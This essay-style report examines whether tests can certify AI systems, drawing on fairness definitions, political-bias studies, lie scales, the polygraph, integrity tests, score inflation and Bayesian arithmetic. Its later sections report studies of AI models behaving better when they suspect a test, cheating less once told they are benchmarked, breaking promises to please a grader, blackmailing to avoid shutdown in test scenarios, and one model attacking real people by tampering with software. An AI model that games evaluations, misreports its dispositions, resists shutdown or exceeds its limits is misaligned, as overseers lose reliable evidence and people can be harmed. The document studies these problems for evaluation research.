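Research on mathematical definitions of a fair test largely stopped after 1976. Cole wrote in 2001 that this research had produced no generally accepted way to decide whether a test was fair. By the mid-1970s, some researchers had concluded that each definition contained a value judgment, which its supporters ought to state openly. Darlington had proposed that institutions say how much predictive accuracy they would give up to admit more people from a disadvantaged group.

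Computer scientists faced the same problem when companies and courts began to use machine learning to make decisions about people. Hutchinson and Mitchell matched the old definitions with the new ones. "Equality of opportunity", introduced in 2016, is Cole's 1973 definition. "Predictive parity" requires that the same share of those selected succeed in each group, a condition that the psychologist Robert Linn described in 1973.

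The conflict between definitions also returned in a dispute over COMPAS, a program that estimates whether criminal defendants will offend again. Its defenders argued that a high score was about equally accurate for Black and white defendants. Its critics pointed out that the program wrongly classed Black defendants as high-risk more often than white defendants. Researchers then proved again that a scoring system can't generally satisfy several of these definitions at once when the outcome it predicts is more common in one group than another.

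### Bias against people and bias towards a party

These definitions concern unequal treatment of groups of people, which can also occur in AI systems. A chatbot might give worse advice to Black users, or refuse more often when someone writes in Spanish. A test of an AI system's values can be biased in a different way, by building in one party's views. A test that counts support for lower taxes as the correct answer favours one side of a political dispute, even if it scores every model by the same rule.

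Testers can look for unequal treatment by changing one detail of a request and comparing the answers. *Poli-Bias* (2026) swapped the countries' names in otherwise identical prompts about international conflicts. It also reworded just the opening sentence, to measure how much the answers varied when the countries stayed the same. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B varied most after this rewording, which means much of its apparent bias was general inconsistency.

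Two of Alibaba's Qwen models rejected a scenario's premise for only one of the two countries in 22.3 and 14.2 percent of pairs, compared with at most 2.8 percent for the other models. This is useful evidence of bias because the tester doesn't have to decide which country is right, but it isn't proof in every case. If a premise is true of one country and false of the other, an honest model should reject it only for the country where it is false. The two federal principles, truth-seeking and neutrality, would then conflict.

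Cleary's definition could help with a test of honesty. A regulator could check whether models with the same honesty score make false statements equally often in use, regardless of which company built them or what language the user writes in. The regulator would need an outcome that both sides accept, and false statements can often serve because many of them can be checked. A tester can't check a model's position on abortion against a later outcome this way.

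The tester must therefore choose a reference point. The measured lean also depends heavily on how the tester asks, as *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) argues, drawing on Swiss politics. Earlier studies repeatedly found that models lean left of centre, but those studies used abstract questionnaires instead of concrete policy decisions with arguments and trade-offs. One of them found left-leaning answers on welfare and the environment but right-leaning answers on law and order. Averaging these answers could make the model look neutral even though it took a side on every subject.

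Language changes the result too. *Bias Beyond Borders* (2026) scored models' answers to 62 political statements in each of many languages, with zero as the neutral point:

| Language of the prompt | Average score | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Portuguese | −2.49 | −3.35 to −1.59 |
| English | −1.10 | −2.07 to −0.04 |
| Spanish | −0.03 | −0.97 to 0.86 |
| Amharic | 1.18 | 0.12 to 2.22 |

The difference between Portuguese and Spanish is large enough that it probably isn't due to chance in which statements the researchers chose. The English and Spanish intervals overlap, so 62 statements can't clearly show whether those two differ. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025) also found differences by language. English prompts consistently produced the most libertarian-left answers, while Turkish, Slovenian and Romanian prompts produced more centrist or right-leaning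 ones, depending on the model. A certificate based on English questions would therefore be weak evidence of how a model answers users of other languages.

Even in one language, "neutral" can refer to several positions. Suppose a test asks how much of the cost of health care the government should pay, from 0 for none to 10 for all. In an imaginary country, the two main parties stand at 3 and 8, and the average voter stands at 6.5. The middle of the scale is 5, and the point halfway between the parties is 5.5. A model that answers 6.5 is neutral relative to the average voter, but leans towards more government spending by the other two standards. In a neighbouring country where the parties stand at 7 and 9, the same answer favours less spending than either party wants.

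The midpoint between the parties can also move while the model stays the same. If the first party shifts from 3 to 1, the midpoint falls from 5.5 to 4.5, and the model appears to lean further. A party could therefore make a model fail by becoming more extreme.

The midpoint is not always a sensible target either. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* suggests that the left lean may come partly from training text that favours liberal opinions and partly from expert consensus that agrees with progressive positions. Correcting for slanted text might make a model fairer, but moving it away from well-supported findings just because one party rejects them would make it less accurate.

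China's standard needs no midpoint because the state specifies which content is unacceptable. A test of this kind would measure agreement with the values of the government that wrote it, even if it were reliable, accurately predicted what a model will say and treated every developer alike. No validity coefficient could show that those values were right. In the United States, memo M-26-04 doesn't specify a midpoint, so a vendor can't know in advance whether an agency will compare its model with the views of the parties, the voters or the experts.

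## Can a test catch a test-taker that has reason to hide?

People with something to hide can often work out which answers will pass a test. American employers tried to catch them with lie scales in questionnaires, then with the polygraph, and after 1988 mainly with written integrity tests. These methods gave some information about groups of applicants, but none could identify a dishonest individual with confidence. AI systems raise a similar problem because recent models often suspect that someone is testing them, and in some experiments they behaved better when there were signs that the tester wanted good behaviour.

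### Lie scales and job applicants

The MMPI, the inventory at issue in *Soroka* and *Karraker*, includes scales for judging whether a person has answered frankly. The L ("lie") scale has 15 statements about small faults nearly everyone has, such as sometimes losing one's temper. Most people deny a few. Someone who denies nearly all of them is probably trying to make a good impression, so the examiner has reason to distrust the other answers too.

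The F scale is used to detect the opposite problem. It has 64 statements that fewer than 10 percent of ordinary people answered in the scored direction. A high score may mean that the person is exaggerating an illness or answering carelessly, but the person may also be very ill.

Sophisticated test-takers could tell what the L scale was for, so in 1946 Paul Meehl and Starke Hathaway added a subtler one, the K scale. They built it partly from the answers of psychiatric patients whose results had looked normal. Examiners add some or all of a person's K score to five of the scales that measure mental disorder, to make up for what the person may have held back. But well-adjusted people also tend to score high on K, so the correction can make a healthy person look less healthy. The L scale has the same weakness, because some strict and scrupulous people really have few of the faults it lists.

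When researchers tell volunteers to make themselves look good on a personality test, scores typically rise by half to one standard deviation. Real job applicants seem to exaggerate less. In 2006 Scott Birkeland and colleagues combined 33 studies that compared job applicants with non-applicants. Applicants scored about .45 standard deviations higher on conscientiousness and emotional stability, and less than .2 higher on the other three Big Five traits. Some of the gap may reflect real differences in personality, because conscientious people may apply for more jobs.

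Exaggeration harms the employer only when some applicants exaggerate more than others. If they all exaggerated equally, their ranking wouldn't change. Suppose that one applicant in five adds a standard deviation to their score by exaggerating, that the others answer frankly, and that the two groups are equally conscientious. If the employer hires the top-scoring tenth, about 55 percent of those hired will have exaggerated.

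Another study is better evidence that job applicants can't easily improve on their first scores than that faking is rare. Joyce Hogan and colleagues (2007) followed 5,266 applicants whom an employer had rejected and who took the same personality test again six months later. No more than about 5 percent improved their score on any scale, and scores were as likely to fall as to rise. But these applicants wanted the job both times, so those who exaggerated on the second test may have done so on the first.

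Employers also gain little by correcting for faking. Deniz Ones and colleagues found in 1996 that correcting personality scores for social desirability, the tendency to give answers that others approve of, did not make them better at predicting job performance. Social desirability scales partly measure real conscientiousness and emotional stability, so the correction removes some of what the employer wanted to know. Even when a lie scale shows that answers look too good, employers can't use it to recover the answers a frank person would have given.

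### The polygraph

The polygraph seemed to avoid this problem by measuring the body. It records breathing, blood pressure, pulse and the electrical response of the skin while an examiner asks questions. In a common method, the examiner compares a person's reactions to a question about the crime and to a vaguer one, such as whether they have ever taken anything that belonged to someone else. A guilty person is supposed to react more to the first question and an innocent person more to the second. The examiner therefore infers a lie from the arousal that the machine detects.

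By the 1980s employers were using the polygraph widely. Congress's Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) estimated that examiners gave more than 2 million tests a year, about three times as many as a decade earlier. FindLaw puts the number at 4 million, 70 to 80 percent of them to screen job applicants.

Mother Jones' *Lie Detector Roulette* (2002) cites Senate testimony that 400,000 workers a year suffered from wrongly failing a polygraph. That would be 20 percent of all tests by OTA's count and 10 percent by FindLaw's. The 400,000 figure can only be a rough estimate, because employers rarely learn whether the applicants they turned away were honest.

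The Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 stopped most private employers from screening applicants with the polygraph. It exempted some security firms and drug companies, and it let employers test workers they reasonably suspected of a particular theft or similar loss. It also exempted government agencies. Mother Jones reports that by about 2002, 62 percent of police departments required applicants to take a polygraph, up from 19 percent in 1964, and the CIA and FBI had tested at least 40,000 applicants and employees.

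The Department of Energy used the polygraph to look for spies at its nuclear weapons laboratories. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) examined whether it could find them. The report measured accuracy using 57 studies, all about specific incidents and most about mock crimes. It found that the polygraph could tell lies from truth at rates "well above chance, though well below perfection" when the examiner asked about a particular event and the person had not been trained to beat the test.

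Screening is harder because an employee may not know whether a chat with a foreign colleague counts as revealing secrets, so a truthful answer can feel like a lie. Fear of not being believed can also produce the same reactions as guilt, and there is some evidence that this happens to truthful members of stigmatized groups. The National Research Council called the evidence as a whole "scanty and scientifically weak".

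The committee illustrated the difficulty with an imaginary workforce of 10,000 people that included 10 spies. It assumed an accuracy index of 0.90, which was more than it thought the polygraph could achieve. An index of 0.90 means that if an examiner tested one spy and one loyal employee, the spy would look more deceptive 90 percent of the time. The committee then worked out the results for a strict cut score, which catches most spies, and a lenient one, which fails few loyal employees:

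| | Strict cut score | Lenient cut score |
|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail | 8 | 2 |
| Spies who pass | 2 | 8 |
| Loyal employees who fail | 1,598 | 39 |
| Loyal employees who pass | 8,392 | 9,951 |

With the strict cut score, only about one in 200 of those who fail is a spy. With the lenient score, about one in 20 is, but eight of the ten spies keep their jobs and access to secrets.

The problem is that the base rate, the share of people tested who have the quality the test looks for, is low. When 999 people in 1,000 are loyal, even a small error rate among them produces far more false alarms than there are spies. A low base rate can also make a poor test look accurate. The lenient cut score classifies more than 99.5 percent of employees correctly, but an agency that tested nobody and declared everyone loyal would be right about 99.9 percent of them.

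The table can also be used to calculate how much a pass lowers the chance that an employee is a spy. That chance is one in 1,000 before the test, about one in 4,200 after a pass at the strict cut score, and about one in 1,250 after a pass at the lenient one. An agency that chooses the lenient cut score to avoid flagging innocent staff therefore learns very little about the 9,959 people it clears.

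Doctors also screen with imperfect tests, but they usually have a more accurate test for patients who test positive. The polygraph has no such follow-up. The committee concluded that the Energy Department shouldn't rely on it to screen employees, and that if agencies used it at all, a failed test should lead only to a detailed investigation.

The committee thought the polygraph could deter spies or prompt confessions, because those effects depend on what people believe about the test. But officials who believe in the test could relax other security checks. Some people may also be able to alter their reactions deliberately, and a trained spy has more reason than a nervous clerk to learn how. The committee found too little research to say how well this works.

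### Written integrity tests

After Congress restricted private employers' use of the polygraph in 1988, many turned to honesty questionnaires. These tests had existed since the 1920s, but the law greatly expanded their market. By 1990, according to FindLaw, about 6,000 organizations were giving up to 5 million of them a year.

The Office of Technology Assessment's *The Use of Integrity Tests for Pre-Employment Screening* (1990) describes two kinds of integrity test. Overt tests include direct questions about dishonesty, such as whether taking small items home from work is stealing. Veiled-purpose tests include questions with no obvious connection to theft, such as how often the applicant blushes.

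Publishers reasoned that thieves give damaging answers to overt questions because they tend to think that stealing is common and forgivable, so they don't realize that their answers are unusual. If so, the test will work on people who have ordinary excuses for petty theft but fail on those who know what the employer wants to hear.

Test publishers increasingly defined integrity to include "counterproductive" behaviour. Depending on the definition, this could cover lateness, misuse of sick leave or even taking part in a strike. These are much more common than detected theft, so they are easier to study. But a test that predicts lateness may not predict stealing, and an applicant who fails an "honesty test" may be suspected of stealing.

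A company could also benefit from a test that didn't work. If an employee harmed someone and the victim sued the company for careless hiring, it could cite the test as evidence that it had screened applicants carefully.

OTA concluded that the research had not clearly shown whether integrity tests could predict dishonest behaviour. It examined five studies that compared applicants' scores with thefts detected later, or with a similar measure. Jones, Arnold and Harris (1991), in *Integrity Testing*, replied that OTA's report might mislead employers and state legislatures. OTA's list of consulted experts includes a John Jones of London House, which published one of the leading tests. If this is the same Jones, he had a commercial interest, but the criticism could still be right. A task force of the American Psychological Association also took a generally favourable view of the tests in 1991.

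Two later meta-analyses reached very different results. *Comprehensive Meta-Analysis of Integrity Test Validities* (Ones, Viswesvaran and Schmidt, 1993) combined 665 validity coefficients based on 576,460 data points and estimated that, after statistical corrections, integrity tests correlated .41 with supervisors' ratings of job performance. A correlation that high would make the tests one of the better ways to choose workers.

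Critics pointed out that much of the evidence came from unpublished studies by the companies that sold the tests. Van Iddekinge, Roth and colleagues (2012), in *The Criterion-Related Validity of Integrity Tests*, therefore included only studies that met professional standards for validation. They found 104, about half of them by publishers, and got much lower figures:

| Outcome | Average correlation | After correction for unreliable measures of the outcome |
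|---|---|---|
| Job performance | .12 | .15 |
| Performance in training | .13 | .16 |
| Counterproductive behaviour at work | .26 | .32 |
| Leaving the job | .07 | .09 |

The uncorrected figure for job performance is about the same as the one for ordinary tests of conscientiousness.

The results also depended on who did the research. The corrected correlation with job performance was .27 in publishers' studies and .12 in everyone else's. Publishers may have been more willing to release good results than bad ones, but they may also have studied different jobs or used better tests. Ones and colleagues replied that the comparison couldn't show bias because it had other possible explanations. They also objected that Van Iddekinge and colleagues had used an incomplete set of studies and had counted some scales that weren't integrity tests. In their answer, *The Critical Role of the Research Question,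 Inclusion Criteria, and Transparency* (2012), Van Iddekinge and colleagues reported that only about 30 percent of the 1993 studies they could obtain met their criteria.

The choice of outcome measure made an even larger difference. Integrity scores correlated .42 with counterproductive behaviour that workers reported themselves, but only .15 with behaviour in employers' records. Shared reliance on self-report could explain the higher figure, since someone who admits to faults on one questionnaire is likely to admit to them on another.

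The lower figure may be misleading too, because records miss most theft. Suppose that 20 percent of workers steal, that employers catch one thief in ten at random, and that a test correlates .42 with actual stealing. Its correlation with recorded theft would be only about .12. So a correlation of .15 with recorded theft could come from a fairly good test if most thieves went undetected, or from a poor test if the records were complete. Telling these apart would take a better record of who stole than either meta-analysis had.

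The studies suggest that an employer that hires high scorers will see somewhat less misconduct. They don't show that the tests catch calculating thieves, who can also keep their thefts out of the records.

### What a pass is worth

The calculation for the polygraph also works for an AI system. Call a system bad if it has the disposition that the test is meant to exclude. Three numbers then determine how likely it is that a system that passed is bad:

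- p is the chance, before the test, that the system is bad
- s is the chance that the test catches a bad system
- c is the chance that a good system passes

Bad systems that pass make up p(1 − s) of all systems tested, and good systems that pass make up (1 − p)c. The chance that a system that passed is bad is the first of these divided by their sum:

P(bad given pass) = p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)c]

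Imagine 1,000 systems, of which 200 are bad, and a test that 95 percent of good systems pass. So p is 0.2 and c is 0.95. The value of a pass then depends on s:

| Chance of catching a bad system (s) | Bad systems that pass | Good systems that pass | Share of passing systems that are bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 20 | 760 | 2.6% |
| 0.3 | 140 | 760 | 15.6% |
| 0.05 | 190 | 760 | 20% |

In the last row, bad systems pass just as often as good ones. The chance that a system is bad is 20 percent both before the test and after a pass, so the result gives the certifier no information. If the test caught fewer than 5 percent of the bad systems, a pass would slightly raise the chance that a system is bad.

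Nobody knows the true value of p for AI systems, and 0.2 is only an illustration. But a certifier can still work out from s and c how much a pass should lower their suspicion. A pass multiplies the odds that a system is bad by (1 − s)/c, whatever those odds were before. With c at 0.95, a pass cuts the odds to about a tenth of what they were when s is 0.9, but only to about three-quarters when s is 0.3.

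Certifiers usually have to estimate s from bad systems they already know about, which may be the easiest to catch. Suppose that 100 of the 200 bad systems misbehave openly and the test catches 90 percent of them, while the other 100 behave well whenever a situation looks like a test, and the test catches only 5 percent of those. A certifier who studied only the first kind would expect 2.6 percent of passing systems to be bad. In fact 105 bad systems would pass, or about 12 percent of all that passed. The test would have removed mainly the systems that were easiest to recognize anyway, and about nine in ten of the bad systems that passed would be the kind that behaves well under test.

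Repeating the test wouldn't help much, because a system that recognized the first test would probably recognize the second.

### How often AI systems suspect a test

Language models, like job applicants, tend to give flattering answers about themselves. Aadesh Salecha and colleagues (2024) gave Big Five questionnaires to several models and varied the number of questions presented at once. Presenting more questions together made the personality test easier to recognise, and the models' answers moved towards the desirable end of each trait. GPT-4's answers moved by 1.2 human standard deviations, more than twice the gap between job applicants and other people. These models are now old, but Kocielnik and colleagues still list social desirability among the known distortions in models' self-reports.

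A model can make itself look good on a questionnaire without wanting anything. Its training text contains many examples of people presenting themselves well on such questionnaires, and raters may have preferred agreeable answers. The certifier ends up with much the same result as from an ambitious applicant.

Models can also recognize behavioural evaluations. Researchers call a model's recognition or suspicion that it is being tested "evaluation awareness", and usually measure it by reading the reasoning the model writes before it acts.

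On 2 December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*. In one of the institute's tests, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 percent of runs that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a figure also reported in the Chinese news article *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网, 2026). The institute's technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that several properties that help people oversee AI systems are weakening, some faster than expected.

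A model that considers whether it is being tested hasn't necessarily concluded that it is. The 96 percent figure also doesn't show by itself whether the model can tell tests from real work. If the model had the same suspicion in 96 percent of its ordinary tasks, it couldn't use that suspicion to behave differently in tests. To find out, researchers would need to measure how often the suspicion occurs in real use.

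Some models are bad at telling a test from real life. In July 2026 Claude Mythos 5 attacked real people outside an AISI test by trying to tamper with software they might use. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations and found that the model often concluded, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. A model that mistakes real life for a test can do harm, which is a different danger from a model behaving well only when watched.

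Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the American level within a few months, according to research reported in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026). DeepSeek's V4 Pro, for example, wrote in its reasoning that a scenario was probably fictional. China's standard relies on banks of short test questions, which a model might recognize as a test more easily than it would a long, realistic task.

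### Does suspicion change behaviour?

The evidence so far is mixed. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, published by OpenAI, compared six models in safety tests and in similar situations in real use. During long tasks, the models came across a warning, a restriction or an obstacle and had to decide how to respond. All six behaved worse in the tests than in real use, the opposite of what we would expect if they had been behaving well just for the test.

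The gap was largest in the models that most often stated a wrong purpose for the test. Hsu and Arnesen then ran an experiment to see whether such ideas affected behaviour. Telling a model only that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it the test's true purpose substantially raised its success rate, and telling it a false purpose substantially lowered it.

The share of runs in which a model suspects a test is therefore a poor measure of how much the suspicion affects the results. A model that suspects a test may look better than it is if it guesses the test's purpose correctly, and worse if it guesses wrong.

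A smaller experiment found the effect that certifiers fear. In peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the author placed two Claude models in a task that offered a tempting way to cheat. The author then added a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring the agent's behaviour:

| Model | Cheated without the line | Cheated with the line |
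|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

Fable 5.1's rate barely changed, while Fable 5.2's fell by about four-fifths. The author calls the work very tentative, since it took only a couple of days and the comparison used a single environment. The result is also less at odds with OpenAI's than it seems, because the added line mentioned behaviour and so hinted to the model at the test's purpose as well as its existence.

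In the 1950s Cronbach and Meehl would have asked whether a score stayed the same when the instructions changed, and Fable 5.2's did not. A certifier who reported only the 7 percent would be describing how the model behaves when it knows someone is measuring its behaviour, which most customers will not tell it.

Anthropic's own figures suggest that awareness of being tested affects some of its models' choices. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), another LessWrong post, examines these figures. Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal activity and had another model score each transcript of an automated audit from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the audited model had treated the situation as a test and that this was connected to a concrete choice it made. Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43 percent of transcripts, compared with 36 percent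 for Claude Opus 5.5, 35 percent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 percent for Claude Opus 5.

As cheema points out, Anthropic doesn't say whether the choices were better or worse than the ones the model would otherwise have made, or by how much. So a customer can't tell whether to adjust the company's test results up or down.

### Behaving well for the grader

A model can pass every honesty test without being honest, and without any plan to deceive, if training has taught it to produce whatever the grader rewards. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a program or another model grades the results, and training makes highly graded behaviour more likely. Developers hope the model will learn to do what they intended, but it may instead learn to work out what the grader rewards, which researchers call reward-seeking.

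Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, explain why ordinary tests can't distinguish a model that values honesty from one that seeks reward. Both act honestly as long as the grader rewards honesty. Their behaviour differs only when the grader rewards something else, or when the model believes it does.

The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, therefore changed what models believed. They trained two copies of the same model, each on a different set of invented documents. According to one set, the grader rewarded completing tasks at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. The other set reversed the two preferences. The researchers used training rather than putting the claims in the prompt, where a capable model might have recognized them as part of a test.

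Each copy then faced a task that it could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor. The researchers did this with an earlier and a later version of OpenAI's o3, taken from the same training run, with about 300 attempts for each result:

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded task completion | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
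|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% |
| Later | 87% | 9% |

Suppose a certifier had tested both versions for honesty, and both had correctly guessed that the test rewarded it. The later version would have broken its promise only 9 percent of the time and looked like the more honest of the two. Yet it was more than twice as likely as the earlier version to break its promise when it believed that the grader wanted the task done, so the better score would have gone to the version with the weaker commitment to honesty.

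Both versions of o3 came from a part of its training that aimed to improve ability and included no safety training, so they don't show how often released models behave this way. The tendency to side with the grader also rose across 14 coding tests, but more clearly on some than on others. Højmark and colleagues also measured the model gpt-oss-120b and versions of it that others had trained to cheat on tests. The average shift towards the grader's preference was 33 percentage points in the original model and 86 in the versions trained to cheat.

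A certifier could use this method to look for the problem, but only with permission to retrain copies of the model. A purchasing office that can only send the model questions couldn't use it.

Evaluation awareness does much less to weaken the evidence from a failed test. In simulations run by Järviniemi and colleagues, Mythos 5 often went ahead with an attack even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that the attack would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other developers. They recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation, whereas a developer may argue that such a result doesn't count because the model thought nothing around it was real.

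The figures for the 1,000 imaginary systems support this advice. If a test catches 30 percent of bad systems, 15.6 percent of the systems that pass are still bad, only slightly less than the 20 percent before testing. But 60 bad systems and 40 good ones fail, so a system that fails is three times as likely to be bad as an untested one.

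## What happens once people train for the test?

A job applicant who fakes an honesty test usually works alone, but pupils and AI systems are prepared by teachers and developers, who may be judged by the score. This preparation can raise the score much more than the quality the test is meant to measure. In one American school district, the typical pupil ranked at the 67th percentile in mathematics on the district's own test, but at the 51st on a test the district had dropped. Anthropic found a similar gap after training a model on cases like those in one of its tests. Other kinds of training have improved results on tests that nobody trained for, so a rise in scores can also reflect real improvement.

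### How scores become inflated

Score inflation is a rise in test scores without an equal rise in the quality the test is meant to measure. It can happen because a test samples only a small part of a large domain. Suppose an examiner draws 40 words at random from a list of 20,000. A pupil who knows 20 of the 40 probably knows about 10,000 words on the list. If a teacher sees the test in advance and teaches the pupil the other 20, the pupil will get full marks and appear to know all 20,000 words, despite having learned only 20 more.

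Teachers rarely see the exact questions, but past tests show them which topics come up and what the questions look like. Let w be the share of a subject that the test regularly covers, T the pupils' gain on those topics, and R their gain on the rest. The score rises by T, so:

true gain = w × T + (1 − w) × R

inflation = T − true gain = (1 − w) × (T − R)

If a test covers 30 percent of mathematics, and pupils gain 20 points on the tested topics and 5 on the others, their score rises by 20 points but their true gain across mathematics is 9.5. The other 10.5 points are inflation. If teachers neglect the untested topics and pupils get 5 points worse at them, the score still rises by 20, but the true gain is only 2.5.

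Preparing for a test does little to inflate scores if the test covers nearly everything that matters, or if the preparation helps just as much with what the test leaves out.

### Campbell's law

In the 1970s the psychologist Donald Campbell, Fiske's co-author, described a more general problem while writing about how governments evaluate social programmes. He argued that the more people use a number to make decisions about society, the stronger the pressure to corrupt it, and the more the number distorts the activity it is supposed to monitor. This is now known as Campbell's law.

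One of his examples was the share of crimes that police solve. When officials judged police departments by this figure, officers could raise it by not recording complaints. Burglars could get lighter sentences by confessing to other unsolved burglaries, possibly including some they had not committed.

Another example came from schools in Texarkana, where companies taught struggling pupils for a fee that depended on their test scores. The companies taught the answers to questions on the final test. They argued correctly that the agreed goal was a higher score on that test, but this was not what the schools wanted. Campbell thought achievement tests could be good indicators when teachers aimed at general competence, but not once the score became the goal. He admitted that most of his evidence was anecdotal.

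### A familiar test and an unfamiliar one

In the late 1980s John Cannell, a doctor in West Virginia, found that nearly every American state reported elementary school scores above the national average. This was possible because the "average" came from a sample of pupils whom publishers had tested years earlier. Researchers compared the scores with results from the National Assessment of Educational Progress, a federal test with no consequences for schools, and concluded that some of the gains since then did not reflect more learning.

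*The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement* (Koretz, Linn and colleagues, 1991) examined this more directly in an unnamed large, poor urban district. The district used one commercial test ("Test C") until 1986, then switched to another ("Test B"). In the median school, third-graders' mathematics scores fell by about half a school year after the switch, but had recovered by 1990. The researchers then gave Test C to 840 third-graders in 36 schools. The median school scored about four months lower in mathematics than it had on the same test in 1986. Changes in the schools' ethnic mix were too small on average to explain this drop.

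Pupils might simply have tried less hard on a test that didn't count. To check, the researchers gave another group a new form of Test B, with different questions and no consequences. The table shows the national percentile rank of the median pupil in each group:

| Comparison | Subject | District's Test B | Other test |
|---|---|---|---|
| New form of Test B | Mathematics | 78 | 78 |
| | Reading | 57 | 55 |
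| | Vocabulary | 61 | 63 |
| Test C | Mathematics | 67 | 51 |
| | Reading | 42 | 38 |
| | Vocabulary | 48 | 35 |

Scores hardly changed on the new form, so low effort probably doesn't explain the gap on Test C. Test C might still have covered mathematics that the district had good reasons to stop teaching. The researchers therefore wrote a third test that matched Test B's content but used different kinds of questions, including open-ended ones. They adjusted for its difficulty using results from two other districts. Pupils still scored lower on it than on Test B, by 15 percentile points in mathematics and 7 in reading.

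A new form of the familiar test therefore did not reveal the inflation. It was revealed by the specially written test and by Test C, even though Test C was an ordinary multiple-choice test much like Test B. The evidence was weaker for reading, where some comparisons showed almost no gap.

In *Source of Lake Wobegon*, Phelps objects that researchers have relied on thin evidence to blame test preparation, much of it from this one study of an unnamed district and unnamed tests, while dismissing deliberate cheating by educators. The secrecy is a weakness because nobody can repeat the study. But if educators had leaked answers or altered answer sheets, scores should have dropped on the new form of Test B, unless practice on the original form happened to make up for the loss.

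### Cheating and coaching

Some teachers cheat. The economists Brian Jacob and Steven Levitt (2003) searched test results from Chicago's elementary schools for classes whose scores jumped one year and fell back the next, and whose pupils had suspicious runs of identical answers. They estimated that serious cheating by teachers or administrators occurred in at least 4 to 5 percent of classrooms each year, and found cheating became more common when more depended on the scores.

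Cheating at that rate could not explain a gap as large as the one Koretz and colleagues found in mathematics. Even if cheating moved 5 percent of pupils from the bottom half to the top, the median would rise by only about five percentile points. Ordinary teaching can have a larger effect because it reaches every class. Lorrie Shepard, one of Koretz's co-authors, recalls in *The Hazards of High-Stakes Testing* (Issues in Science and Technology) that teachers spent no time on higher-order thinking when tests covered only simple skills.

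Preparation has limits too. Companies that coached students for the SAT advertised average gains of 100 points or more, often calculated by comparing scores before and after a course. But students who retake the SAT tend to improve anyway, because they have had practice and more schooling. In a 2009 review for an association of college admissions counsellors, Derek Briggs concluded that coaching itself added about 10 to 20 points in mathematics and 5 to 10 in reading, on sections scored from 200 to 800. Even gains this small could matter near a cut score, and some colleges said they could affect an applicant's chances.

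### When a model has seen the test

Developers can train a language model for a test without meaning to. They train models on text from much of the public web, where researchers publish their tests and discuss how earlier models did. Researchers call it contamination when test questions or close copies of them get into the training data.

On a mathematics test, contamination lets a model recall answers it couldn't have worked out. This matters less on a test of values, since most current models can already tell that blackmail is wrong. The greater danger is that a model will recognize a well-known scenario and behave as the testers hope.

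*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) examined what happens when a developer deliberately trains for a value test. It avoided this problem by using models that Anthropic had pretrained before it published the test. The test gives a model a goal in a fictional workplace and an unethical way to achieve it. In one scenario, the model can try to avoid being shut down by threatening to expose an employee's affair. In others, it can sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

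The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4 several kinds of extra training. They measured the amount in tokens, which are words or pieces of words:

| Extra training | Tokens | Misbehaviour on the test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Similar scenarios in which the model behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar scenarios in which it also gives ethical reasons | about 30 million | about 3% |
| A larger set of scenarios with reasons | 85 million | about 1% |
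| Advice to people facing ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

Examples of good behaviour helped only a little on their own, but much more when they explained the reasons for it. The most efficient training used conversations in which a person faced the dilemma and the model gave advice, even though these looked least like the test, where the model itself had to act. The quality of the advice was crucial. Misbehaviour rose to 19 percent when the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why.

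Kutasov and colleagues ran a separate automated audit for other kinds of misbehaviour. Training on scenarios like the test did not reduce misbehaviour in that audit, and the model trained on advice did best overall. They consider training on such scenarios risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without removing much of it.

Anthropic had used such training on Claude Sonnet 4.5, a publicly released model. It almost never resorted to blackmail in the test, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, the researcher Neel Nanda says Sonnet 4.5 did extremely well on misalignment tests because it realized it was being tested. Both explanations could be true, since training on many imitation tests might also teach a model to recognize real ones.

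### Does training on principles carry over?

Anthropic also trained models on documents about the constitution and stories about AI systems behaving well. This reduced the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 percent, although the stories weren't written to resemble the test. In further experiments, the benefits of training on the constitution lasted through later reinforcement learning. But Anthropic designed the training, the test and the audit, and it ran most of the experiments on its small and medium-sized models.

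OpenAI had less success with a related method. Its *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that training a model on documents about misaligned AI made it behave worse in situations close to those in the documents, but the effect tended to disappear after the model learned to reason. In more realistic tests, documents about well-behaved AI produced much the same results as documents about misaligned AI. OpenAI used different documents and a different model, so its results don't refute Anthropic's, but they suggest that a certifier shouldn't assume training on principles will work for every developer.

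Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, show why good answers on trained cases reveal little about a model's values. They trained two models on documents describing different intended values, then gave both the same examples of good behaviour. The models could still adopt different values, and a test made up of cases like the shared examples might not distinguish them.

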